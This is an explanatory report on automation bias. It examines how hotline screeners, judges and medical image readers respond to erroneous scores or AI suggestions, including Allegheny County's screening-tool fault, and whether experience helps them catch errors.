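Staff investigate 54% of referrals that show a risk score of 12 but should show a 16. That is 8 percentage points more than the 46% for referrals that correctly show a 12, so staff are correcting for the error. But it is 4 percentage points less than the 58% for referrals that correctly show a 16, so the error still causes some missed investigations.

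The next table compares this imaginary hotline with the real one. The figures for the same shown score come from Cheng and Chouldechova. The figures for the same assessed score come from a version of Fogliato and colleagues' regression that gives results in percentage points.

| Change in the chance of an investigation | Compared with the same shown score | Compared with the same assessed score |
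|---|---|---|
| Imaginary hotline, score too low | +8 points | −4 points |
| Imaginary hotline, score too high | −8 points | +4 points |
| Allegheny, score too low | +12 points | +9 points |
| Allegheny, score too high | −4 points | +2 points |

For scores that were too high, Allegheny follows the imaginary pattern. Staff corrected for part of the error, and the rest may have led to some needless investigations. The +9 for scores that were too low is strange. A lower score should not make staff more worried about a child, but the +9 means they investigated a referral more often when the screen showed a 12 than when it showed the correct 16.

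The most likely explanation is that these referrals were more worrying than others with the same assessed score, in ways that staff could see or hear. Fogliato and colleagues checked this in 14,263 referrals that staff had screened in. Among referrals with the same assessed score, the odds that the county offered the family services or reopened an old case were 2.8 times as high when the score had been too low as when it had been right. According to the county, the investigators who visit families never see the score, so it could not have influenced them.

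If so, the 12 points probably overstate how much staff were correcting. Suppose that, at the imaginary hotline, referrals with scores that were too low were also 13 points more likely to be investigated for some other reason. The −4 in the table would become +9, as at Allegheny, but the +8 would become +21, and 13 of those 21 points would have nothing to do with the error in the score. We can't subtract 9 from 12 to find how much staff at Allegheny really corrected, because the two studies covered different periods and adjusted for different things.

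The main regression, which covered 23,626 referrals from before and after the tool's launch, shows the same pattern. At the same assessed score, the odds of an investigation were 70% higher when the shown score was too low (a coefficient of 0.530) and 19% higher when it was too high (0.174). A missing flag lowered the odds by 20% (−0.220), but 86% of the referrals with missing flags also had scores that were too low. For referrals with both errors, adding the two coefficients gives odds about 36% higher than with the correct score and flag.

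The wrongly added flags are the best evidence of automation bias at the hotline, although there were only 41. A flag and score that were both too high more than doubled the odds of an investigation (a combined coefficient of 0.895, p = 0.02, above the researchers' threshold of 0.01). Investigators were also less likely to find that these families needed services. The 2020 paper's result was more reassuring, with staff screening in 57% of wrongly flagged referrals, compared with 66% of all flagged ones. But with about 41 referrals, the margin of error on the 57% would be around 15 points either way. The two results could both be true if staff resisted wrong flags somewhat but not completely.

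### Were staff really correcting errors?

To test whether the fault affected referrals at random, Fogliato and colleagues trained two models to predict the size of the error from other information about the referral. Both did much better than chance. This makes sense, since a query that wrongly returns zero causes no error if the right answer was zero, and families with more on record had more values that could wrongly become zero.

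The fault also made scores too high more often for white children than for Black children. When the displayed scores were the same, staff screened in referrals about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often. Once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for whether each score was too low, right or too high, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. Someone who looked only at the displayed scores could have mistaken an effect of the fault, or of how staff responded to it, for a direct effect of race.

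Researchers could better separate correction from the effect of more worrying cases if they knew which calls from before August 2016 the fault would have affected. They could then check whether staff investigated those calls more often even without a score to correct. But neither the county nor the researchers managed to reproduce the fault, so they can't calculate the wrong scores those calls would have received.

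The assessed score is also an imperfect standard. The county's 2024 summary calls the assessed scores "true scores", but the county later stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A screener who dismissed a referral with an assessed score of 19 might therefore have been right about the child. Cheng and Chouldechova say they studied patterns in decisions, not whether the decisions were good. The evidence on services helps to show whether they were good, but it exists only for families that staff chose to investigate.

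Staff could also have offset the errors without noticing them, by disregarding the score and judging each case for themselves. Their decisions would look the same in the data as those of staff who spotted the bad scores.

Staff paid some attention to the tool. After its launch, they screened in 77% of the referrals whose assessed scores qualified for a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. Fogliato and colleagues found no similar shift between 2015 and early 2016, before the launch, so a gradual trend probably doesn't explain the change.

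But most referrals that should have had a flag did not show one, so the flag alone can't explain the increase. Many still had fairly high scores. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family histories in general. If that is right, the tool could have helped staff correct its errors by changing what they looked for in the file.

Other evidence suggests that staff relied mostly on their own view of the case. The county's summary cites a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues in which screeners rated the risk and the threat to safety in each case. Their decisions matched their own ratings more closely than they matched the tool's score.

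Cheng and Chouldechova's results from before and after the February 2019 repair also fit this. Among otherwise similar referrals about Black and white children, each extra point on the shown score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of 0.6 percentage points while the fault lasted and 1.9 after the repair. Staff who mostly judged cases for themselves would produce this change without working any differently, because the repaired score agreed better with what they could read in the file. However, the county had also introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018, according to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), and staff may have found its scores more convincing.

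Screeners remained unaware of the fault, which is surprising if they had often recognised scores as malfunctions. But they had reasons to overlook it. A prediction can be far from a screener's own view even when the software is working, and screeners later told interviewers that they did not know which data went into the score.

An organisation should care whether its staff judge every case for themselves or notice which scores are wrong. Staff who judge every case for themselves can protect families from a wrong score if they have time to read the file, but they may gain little from accurate scores and may never report the fault. Staff who notice that particular scores are wrong can report them and still use the rest. The hotline data give good evidence that staff did not blindly follow the score, but almost none that they could tell which scores were wrong.

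### Judges with miscalculated worksheets

Courts in Maryland provide a similar natural experiment, without a computer model. Court professionals there use a worksheet to calculate the sentence the state's guidelines recommend, and sometimes make mistakes. Bushway, Owens and Piehl used these mistakes in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012) to study how far judges follow the recommendation. Each worksheet has a correct answer under the guidelines, so what counts as an error is clearer than at the hotline, although the guidelines may still recommend the wrong sentence for a particular defendant.

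For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low and to discount those that were mistakenly too high. Hotline staff did roughly the opposite, correcting more when the score was too low. So people do not seem to be generally better at spotting errors in one direction. Judges may have been more willing to accept errors that favoured leniency, and hotline staff more willing to accept errors that favoured protecting a child. In both groups, part of what looks like error detection could be a preference for one kind of outcome.

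The difference between high and low errors disappeared for property and drug offences, which are simpler and which judges see more often. Either familiarity or simplicity could equally explain this. Bushway and colleagues also found that people who completed more worksheets made fewer errors on them. This shows that experience helped people avoid making mistakes, which is a different skill from catching someone else's. The mistakes ultimately had little effect on how long people spent in prison, apparently because parole boards counteracted much of the guidelines' remaining influence.

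### The tool today

Allegheny County still uses the tool. Its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated official page that was online in late 2026, describes the score as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience harm within two years. The model itself predicts whether a judge will order the child removed from home in that time, according to the county's 2024 summary. In a paper accepted in May 2026, Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues find that the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in both screening decisions and removals from home.

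The county has changed what staff see. Under the rules described in 2024, a referral that scores 18 to 20 and involves a child under 16 falls under a "high-risk protocol", and one that scores 1 to 12 and involves only children aged 7 or older falls under a "low-risk protocol". For these referrals, the screen shows the protocol's name instead of a number, and the software selects a default, which is an investigation under the high-risk protocol and a dismissal under the low-risk one. Supervisors can override the default and regularly do. The county also planned to give screeners individual feedback on when their overrides improve or weaken decisions. They had no such feedback during the fault.

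A similar fault would have different effects under the 2024 rules. During the original fault, a screener still decided whether to dismiss a referral whose score fell from 16 to 12. Now, the same drop on a referral about two teenagers would hide the score and make dismissal the default. The screener could not compare the score with what they had heard on the call, and a supervisor would have to override the default before anyone investigated.

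## Senior screeners, junior screeners and supervisors at the hotline

Before August 2016, screeners at the Allegheny hotline judged a family's risk from the county's databases, without a score. Many of them were still in the job when the software fault began showing them wrong scores, and they knew how to find the correct information themselves. Fogliato and colleagues wondered whether this experience explained why staff had not simply followed the wrong scores, and whether people hired after the tool's launch would do as well. If not, the county might need to teach new staff to work from the databases.

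Cheng and Chouldechova compared senior and junior screeners using records that identify the screener on each referral. The two groups made almost the same correction for scores that were too low, although Cheng and Chouldechova had thought it reasonable to expect experienced screeners to adjust better to the algorithm's errors. The evidence is less certain for scores that were too high.

### The three groups of screeners

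The records cover 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, excluding those on which staff had no choice, such as allegations of abuse that Pennsylvania requires the county to investigate. Of the 76 screeners, 11 were senior (at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool's launch) and 16 were junior (at least 300 referrals, all after the launch). The other 49 counted as temporary staff.

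| | Seniors | Juniors | Temporary staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 11 | 16 | 49 |
| Referrals | 11,680 | 9,803 | 7,253 |
| Referrals per screener | 1,062 | 613 | 148 |
| Average shown score, to July 2018 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.1 |
| Average assessed score, to July 2018 | 14.6 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

The temporary group includes screeners the county hires to help with the caseload, along with anyone who fits neither the senior nor the junior definition. Both a newcomer who resigned after 200 referrals and a screener with ten years' service who left soon after the launch belong to it. Comparing seniors with juniors is therefore more informative than comparing either with this group.

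The records include decisions from some juniors' first weeks at work, because each screener keeps the same label throughout and the 300 referrals are a total. The analysis averages these early decisions with ones the same people made a year or more later.

The three groups saw similar mixes of right and wrong scores. Their cases also carried similar risk, as far as the tool could measure it.

### Who investigated more, and who followed the score

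Seniors screened in a larger share of their referrals than juniors or temporary staff did at every shown score. At a score of 13, about the average, the gap was roughly 12 percentage points with each group. Adjusting for the month, the supervisor and the details of the referral reduced the gap at that score to about 6 points with juniors and 4 with temporary staff.

Juniors' decisions followed the score more closely than seniors' did. Each extra point on the shown score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of 1.1 percentage points for juniors and 0.8 for seniors, a small but statistically significant difference. As a result, the adjusted gap between the two groups' investigation rates shrinks from almost 10 percentage points at a score of 1 to under 4 at a score of 20.

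Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that juniors may rely on the tool slightly more because they never did the job without it. However, temporary staff followed the score no more closely than seniors did. Cheng and Chouldechova's explanation, which they could not test, is that seniors may put more weight on their own judgement, while temporary staff may use the tool too rarely to get used to it.

Timing could also explain the difference. Juniors joined gradually, so a larger share of their referrals probably came after the fault was repaired. Staff in general followed the score more closely after the repair, by about 1.3 percentage points per score point. If the share of referrals from after the repair was about 24 percentage points higher for juniors than for seniors, timing alone could produce the whole difference.

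Seniors still investigated more often than juniors after the fault was repaired, which suggests that their higher rate was not just a response to the fault. Among otherwise similar referrals about white children, juniors investigated about 8 percentage points less often than seniors up to July 2018 and about 6 points less often after the repair, a change well within the margin of error. This comparison is useful because a test that compares right scores with wrong ones would miss a general adjustment for the fault. Most of the wrong scores were too low, so a screener who sensed that scores generally ran low would have been right to investigate more at every score.

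Cheng and Chouldechova also checked whether experience affected how staff treated Black and white children with the same score. They found no significant difference between the three groups, either during the fault (p = 0.34) or after it (p = 0.19).

### Correction by seniors and juniors

The main test covers 12,981 referrals without a flag. For each group of screeners, Cheng and Chouldechova compared referrals with the same shown score and estimated how much the chance of an investigation changed when that score was too low or too high instead of correct. They made the same adjustments as in their estimates for all staff. Because decisions by the same screener tend to be alike, they did not treat them as independent when calculating the standard errors.

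The table gives their results and those for flagged referrals, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from their estimates and standard errors, assuming that the estimates for seniors and juniors are independent. A positive number in that column means that seniors corrected more.

| | Seniors | Juniors | Temporary staff | Seniors' advantage over juniors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
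| No flag, score too low | +13.8 | +14.8 | +14.0 | −1.0 (−6 to +4) |
| No flag, score too high | −2.0 | +1.7 | −1.5 | +3.7 (−1 to +9) |
| Flag, score too low | +5.7 | +1.9 | +6.3 | +3.8 (−5 to +12) |
| Flag, score too high | −5.2 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +6.9 (−2 to +16) |

When an unflagged score was too low, all three groups were about 14 percentage points more likely to investigate. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.91).

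The juniors' correction was 1 point larger than the seniors', with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points smaller to 6 points larger. This interval is more informative than the p-value. The standard errors are 1.45 points for seniors and 1.97 points for juniors, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.45² + 1.97²), or about 2.4 points.

The two estimates come from the same regression, so they are not fully independent, but this seems to make little difference. Assuming independence gives a test statistic of 0.09 for the comparison of all three groups, close to the 0.10 that Cheng and Chouldechova report.

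The data are therefore precise enough to rule out a large advantage in this comparison. An advantage of more than about 4 points would be hard to reconcile with the hotline results, whereas the imaginary veterans at offices B and C had advantages of 20 and 10 points over novices.

The senior screeners look most like the veterans at office A, who investigated more often both when the tool was right and when it was wrong. Seniors were about 6 percentage points more likely than juniors to investigate when an unflagged score was too low, and about 7 points more likely when the score was right.

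Senior screeners show no advantage when the comparison is made in odds either. The odds of an investigation were higher when the score was too low than when it was right, by a factor of 3.0 for seniors and 3.9 for juniors.

Juniors followed the score slightly more closely than seniors and still corrected as much. These findings are compatible because the difference in how closely they followed it was only 0.3 percentage points per score point. If a score was 3 points too low, that would make juniors only about 1 percentage point less likely than seniors to investigate, a difference too small for the test to detect.

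### Flagged referrals and the supervisors' part

Another 1,494 referrals carried the "mandatory" screen-in flag, but staff dismissed 37% of them with a supervisor's approval. Cheng and Chouldechova used these referrals to study whether supervisors' decisions varied with the experience of the screener who handled the call.

The researchers did not measure the supervisors' own experience. Their regression adjusts for how readily each supervisor investigates in general, which would also remove any overall difference between long-serving and new supervisors. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether long-serving supervisors are better at catching errors.

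The screener's part is also hard to separate from the supervisor's, because the analysis uses the final decision. The county dismissed a flagged referral only if someone proposed a dismissal and a supervisor agreed. If senior screeners' flagged referrals led to fewer investigations, the reason could be that the seniors proposed more dismissals or that supervisors agreed with them more often.

Flagged scores that were too low are a weak test of whether experience helps. A flagged referral always shows a score of at least 18, and the scale stops at 20, so the score can be at most 2 points too low. Staff had little to correct, and the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.63).

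When a flagged score was too high, seniors' referrals were 5 points less likely to lead to an investigation than when the score was right, and this drop is significant on its own (p < 0.01). For juniors and temporary staff, the chance of an investigation rose slightly. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that seniors may be better at giving a supervisor reasons not to investigate.

However, a significant result for seniors and a non-significant one for juniors do not establish that the two groups differ. The direct comparison of the three groups gives p = 0.24. The interval for the seniors' advantage over juniors runs from about −2 to +16 points, so the true advantage could be zero, or larger than the whole correction for scores that were too low.

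The interval is wide because flagged scores were rarely too high. In the records that Fogliato and colleagues studied, which cover an overlapping period, only 93 of 932 flagged referrals had scores that were too high. At the same rate, the number among the 1,494 would be about 150, divided among three groups of screeners. Sixty of the 93 should have had a flag anyway. Staff have little reason to treat a referral differently if the screen shows 20 when it should show 19 and the flag belongs there in either case.

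Seniors also did somewhat better than juniors when an unflagged score was too high. Averaging the flagged and unflagged results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives seniors an advantage of about 4 points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 9. This is weak evidence, partly because the two results were picked out after the fact and came from the same screeners. Temporary staff also make the comparison harder to interpret, because they resembled the seniors on unflagged referrals and the juniors on flagged ones.

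All these intervals may be somewhat too narrow. There were only 11 seniors, and standard errors that account for similarity between one person's decisions tend to be too small when the sample includes few people.

The supervisors may deserve a closer look. Before adjustment, senior screeners' flagged referrals were 25 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation when the score was too low than when it was right. Adjusting for the month and the supervisor reduced the difference to 5 points, so most of it reflected which supervisor was responsible or when the call came in. Cheng and Chouldechova do not explain why.

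### Harder cases for seniors

Supervisors told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes give more complex cases to more experienced screeners. Senior and junior screeners' calls had nearly equal average scores, so the score apparently does not capture what supervisors mean by complexity. If supervisors use unrecorded signs, such as background noise, to pick out worrying calls for seniors, this could explain why seniors investigate more.

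If seniors' cases were more worrying whether the score was right or wrong, seniors would investigate more often in both situations. The difference between the two rates could stay the same, so the more worrying cases would not necessarily distort the comparison of how much screeners correct for errors.

But harder cases could hide an advantage if the score matters less in them. Suppose that seniors correct by 20 points on ordinary cases and juniors by 15. On complex cases, both correct by only 5, because the allegations are so serious that staff usually investigate whatever the score. If complex cases make up 40% of the seniors' work and 10% of the juniors', both groups will average 14 points:

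Seniors: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14

Juniors: 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14

Seniors could also falsely appear better than juniors if supervisors gave seniors the alarming calls with low scores. Supervisors could hardly have done so on purpose, because the tool produced a score only after a screener had taken the call.

### Who stayed and who left

Child welfare agencies lose staff quickly, and the seniors are the ones who stayed. If weaker screeners were more likely to leave, the seniors would be better than experience alone would make them, and their lack of any advantage would be even more surprising. If the best screeners left, perhaps because the county promoted them, comparing juniors with the remaining seniors would understate how much experience helps. The records do not show which happened.

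The juniors are a selected group too, because they had to stay for at least 300 referrals. Newcomers who struggled and soon quit count as temporary staff instead, which could make juniors look better than typical new hires. But temporary staff, who handled only 148 referrals each on average, also corrected by 14 points when an unflagged score was too low. If early leavers had been much worse at this and had made up much of the temporary group, the group's correction should have been smaller.

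### What "senior" leaves out

"Senior" describes people who worked at the hotline before the tool was launched. The seniors averaged about 29 referrals a month in these records, so 300 referrals would take about ten months. A senior could therefore have started less than a year before the launch or twenty years before it. The analysis treats both the same, so it cannot show whether people keep improving over a career.

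Senior screeners had also started using the tool before the juniors, so a habit of accepting its errors could have cancelled out any benefit from their longer practice in judging families.

Long-serving screeners also differed from one another, which an average for all seniors could hide. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at seven screeners who had each handled at least 500 referrals before the launch and at least 500 after it. Even before the launch, when screeners had no score to see, three of the seven made decisions that tracked the assessed score especially closely. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that these three may have relied more on the kind of information the tool uses and less on what callers told them. Screeners who work that way would be well placed to notice when a score left out part of a family's history.

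### Large errors and small ones

The regression counts a score as too low whether it is off by 1 point or by 10. About 10% of all referrals had errors of more than 5 points and 53% had scores that were too low, so these large errors made up at most a fifth of the scores that were too low. If seniors had an advantage of 15 percentage points on those errors and none on the rest, their average advantage would be less than 3 percentage points, which is within the interval.

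An organisation may care most about large errors, because a score of 8 that should be 18 could change what happens to a child, while a score of 15 that should be 16 rarely will. The finding that seniors had no large advantage mostly concerns small errors.

### Help from colleagues

Screeners write a report with a recommendation for a supervisor, even when the referral has no flag. If supervisors noticed problems that juniors had missed, the final decisions would make juniors look better at correcting errors than they were. Adjusting for the supervisor's identity does not solve this, because it accounts for how lenient each supervisor is in general but not for the extra help a supervisor gives to juniors.

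Juniors may also have learned from the seniors around them. Because juniors followed the score more closely, Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies with high turnover to preserve their institutional knowledge when they introduce an algorithm. The correction results do not show that juniors lacked any knowledge they needed, but those results come from an office where seniors still handled 41% of the referrals. If the juniors corrected well because a senior had shown them how to search the databases, an office with no seniors might do worse.

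### Were the extra investigations worthwhile?

Cheng and Chouldechova studied decisions but not their outcomes, so they could not say whether senior screeners were right to investigate more. The senior screeners may have found children in danger whom junior screeners would have missed, or they may have sent investigators to families who did not need them.

The same gap affects the results on correction. If a senior and a junior each handled 100 referrals with scores that were too low, and each investigated 14 more than they would have with correct scores, their correction would be identical. But the senior might have chosen the 14 children in the most danger while the junior chose less well, in which case the senior would have protected more children.

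Outcome data could help to settle this. Fogliato and colleagues had records of which investigations led to services for the family, but they reported the results for all staff together. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), commissioned by the county, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince judged the accuracy of screening by checking whether investigations of screened-in children led to further action and whether anyone reported screened-out children again within two months. Researchers could apply both measures to seniors and juniors separately, for right and wrong scores. If the seniors' extra investigations led to further action as often as the juniors' investigations did, the seniors' greater readiness to investigate would look like good judgement, but if they did so much less often, it would look more like excessive caution.

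## Experiments that give medical image readers wrong advice

At the hotline, nobody knew for certain the correct score for a case, and seniors and juniors never handled the same call. Experiments with planted errors avoid both problems because researchers choose cases whose answers they know, decide which of the tool's outputs to make wrong, and show the same cases to newcomers and veterans. Medical images suit this method because specialists can establish the right answer beforehand and a reader needs little more than a screen.

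These experiments are less realistic than clinical work because no patient depends on the answer, readers often lack the medical history they would have at work, and the tool errs far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Some researchers instead use a real tool's mistakes on cases with known answers. Those mistakes are more realistic, but they may occur in unusual cases, as they did at the hotline.

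### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

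The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. The lengths of experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
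|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 misleading suggestions, inexperienced readers gave the right category an average of 2.4 times and very experienced readers 5.5 times. The difference is 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 38 calculated from the published standard deviations, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even with only five very experienced readers. Moderately experienced readers, who had eight months more experience than the inexperienced readers, did only 5 points better than them, with an interval from −6 to +16.

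The very experienced readers corrected more of the tool's wrong suggestions without rejecting more of its right ones. They rejected 18% of the right suggestions, and the inexperienced readers rejected 20%. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers replaced it with the right category 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the inexperienced readers. The inexperienced readers therefore corrected wrong suggestions no more often than they rejected right ones. The very experienced readers resemble the veterans at the imaginary office B, who overrode the tool more often than novices only when it was wrong.

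However, the accuracy of about 80% in the table comes from cases where the AI's suggestion was correct. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested anyone without the AI, Diagnostic Imaging reports. Correct suggestions presumably raised accuracy, so the falls of 60 and 37 points probably overstate how much harm wrong advice does compared with no advice.

Without that baseline, the very experienced readers may have done better either because they read mammograms better or because wrong advice misled them less. If the inexperienced readers would have got 45% of the 12 mammograms right without advice and the very experienced 71%, wrong advice lowered both groups' scores by about 25 points, and the gap between them came only from skill at reading mammograms. But if both groups would have got 70% right, wrong advice lowered the inexperienced readers' score by 50 points and the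 very experienced readers' score by 25. In the first case, a hospital could find its best reviewers by testing how well people read mammograms without AI. In the second, it would also need to test how they respond to bad advice.

Self-doubt may have contributed. The inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10 and their own ratings a median of 2.

A larger experiment by some of the same researchers seems to contradict these results. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms each, with a separate suggestion for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. The radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Their average error did not vary significantly with their experience of reading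 mammograms.

That average is a poor guide to who resisted the wrong suggestions, because it seems to count ratings above the truth as positive and ratings below it as negative, so they cancel out. The radiologists got 36% of the ratings wrong, each by at least one category, so an average that ignored direction would be at least 0.36. When Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues compared radiologists with more and less experience of AI, the averages were 0.06 and 0.05. Half of the planted errors were too high and half too low, by matching amounts, so a radiologist who copied all eight would have an average error of zero on them, as would one who got all eight right. The lack of a difference between the two groups is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of experience.

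Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also grouped the decisions by how many mammograms people read in a week. Correct answers after viewing a wrong suggestion were proportionally most common among radiologists who read fewer than five a week and those who read more than 50. This doesn't look like steady improvement with practice, although weekly volume is not the same as years in the job.

### Readers tested with and without the tool

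In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI program and once without. The readings without AI provided the baseline that the mammogram experiment lacked. On ten of the scans, the program had wrongly marked a harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel. These were the program's own mistakes, which the researchers had selected from a clinic's records.

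| Readers (three in each group) | False alarms rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without and with the program | MRI follow-ups recommended for 30 false alarms, without and with | Real aneurysms found, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 63%, 23% | 9, 21 | 69%, 100% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 60%, 47% | 7, 9 | 97%, 97% |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 63%, 63% | 8, 6 | 94%, 97% |

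The false alarms significantly changed the residents' ratings of harmless vessels, but not those of the other two groups. The neuroradiologists did use the program, since their average reading time fell by 23%, compared with 28% for the residents.

The neuroradiologists' skill could have been just as important as any greater willingness to disagree with a machine, even though all three groups rated the false-alarm sites about equally without the program. A reader may rate a site "certainly not" an aneurysm because they recognised a bulge as harmless or because they never noticed it. Working alone, the residents missed about three in ten real aneurysms, so they probably overlooked some harmless bulges too. Once the program marked a bulge, they had to judge it, and they may not have known enough to dismiss it.

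Each group had three readers, so one unusual reader could change the result. Kim and colleagues based their sample size on the number of readings, but 30 readings from three residents are much weaker evidence about residents in general than one reading from each of 30 residents.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited many more people but gave each only three examinations. In the study, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones judged whether X-rays of the arm or hand showed an abnormality. They first decided alone, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's answer and its percentage confidence. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used in the study.

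On the nine examinations where the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the AI was right, the radiographers gained 14.7 points and the students 13.0, so the radiographers were not ignoring the AI.

The difference between the two falls is weak evidence. Rainey and colleagues did not test it, and it rests on only 53 final decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. Their percentages are averages across examinations, so an examination that few people saw counts as much as one that many did. If every decision counts equally, the fall is 6.4 points for students and 4.1 for radiographers, and most of the difference disappears. Radiographers were also already 9.6 points ahead of the students before anyone saw the AI's output. They finished 14.9 points ahead, and chance could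 explain either lead.

Wrong advice from an AI model made pathologists less accurate at every level of experience. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, asked 11 pathologists to tell two types of liver cancer apart on 80 slides, once with the model's advice and once without. The advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 when it was right and cut them by about three-quarters when it was wrong.

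Kiani and colleagues write that both effects held across all experience levels. So wrong advice harmed specialists too, but it may have harmed some groups more than others, and the paper describes no test of that. The model was wrong in about 16% of cases, so each group of three pathologists made only about 38 decisions with wrong advice.

Groups of three readers are too small to answer the question. If readers vary as much as they did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, a study would need about 23 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy under wrong advice. With three in each group, the true difference would have to be more than 30 points for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

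Kiani and colleagues' study also shows why years in a profession can be a poor measure of task experience. Three of the pathologists had practised for 16, 25 and 29 years but had not diagnosed these cancers for at least five years. Without the AI, they were right 84% of the time, about the same as the trainees (86%). Two pathologists who had only one year of independent practice, but whose recent training included these cancers, scored 97%. Specialists who regularly diagnosed these cancers scored 95%.

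### Overall benefit and resistance to errors

A study can also miss an experience advantage by combining the effects of good and bad advice. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 conditions on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. They measured the benefit of AI as the reduction in a radiologist's error on a scale from 0 to 100. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit, either separately or together.

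This is the largest of these studies, and it is good evidence against giving AI only to newcomers, or only to veterans, on the assumption that they will gain most. It is much weaker evidence about who resists wrong advice, because large AI errors were rare. When the AI's prediction was more than 80 points off, it raised the radiologists' own error by about 17 points on average, but there were only 371 such cases, compared with more than 176,000 in which the AI was less than 20 points off. If a group of radiologists had resisted those large errors twice as well, its overall benefit from AI would have improved by less than 0.02 points.

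The two effects can also offset each other. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the residents gained the most from the program's correct alerts and lost the most from its false ones, while the neuroradiologists gained little and lost nothing. A single figure for overall benefit could make these groups look alike.

Other studies suggest that less experienced readers gain more overall from AI assistance. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found this in several papers, but many of the studies had only one reader in an experience group.

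Someone who does badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will usually do better on a second attempt, with or without AI. Yu and colleagues also found that this can distort estimates of who benefits from AI. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain more when the researchers used the same cases to measure both unaided skill and the benefit of AI, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. The same effect could mislead researchers who sort readers by unaided accuracy to see who resists wrong advice.

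In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The more experienced participants relied less on the AI. This does not show that they were better at resisting its errors, because people who discount all advice would also score low on reliance.

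Rosbach and colleagues separately measured automation bias, which they defined as replacing a correct estimate with the AI's inaccurate one, and found a rate of 7%. They would need to compare this rate between more and less experienced participants to show that experience helps.

### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors can now also ask a language model, which can explain its answer and cite sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong.

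The citations seemed to matter a lot. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the model's wrong answer, but in 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These figures rely on the physicians' own judgments of the citations, and those who were already sure of their answer may have judged more harshly, which would exaggerate the citations' effect.

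This experiment is too small to show whether more experienced physicians are better at noticing that a citation doesn't support a claim. Of the 46 physicians, 20 had at least ten years of experience after residency, and only three were still residents. The whole group produced only 48 cases in which the physician was right and the model wrong, or about one per physician.

Other studies of language models compare levels of experience but measure overall performance. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians, seven at each of four experience levels, each diagnosed five cases. Specialists in blood diseases did better than the others at first, but the levels did not differ significantly after the physicians saw the model's suggestions. If the less experienced physicians caught up by adopting those suggestions, their performance may depend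 heavily on the model being right. But with so few physicians and cases, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

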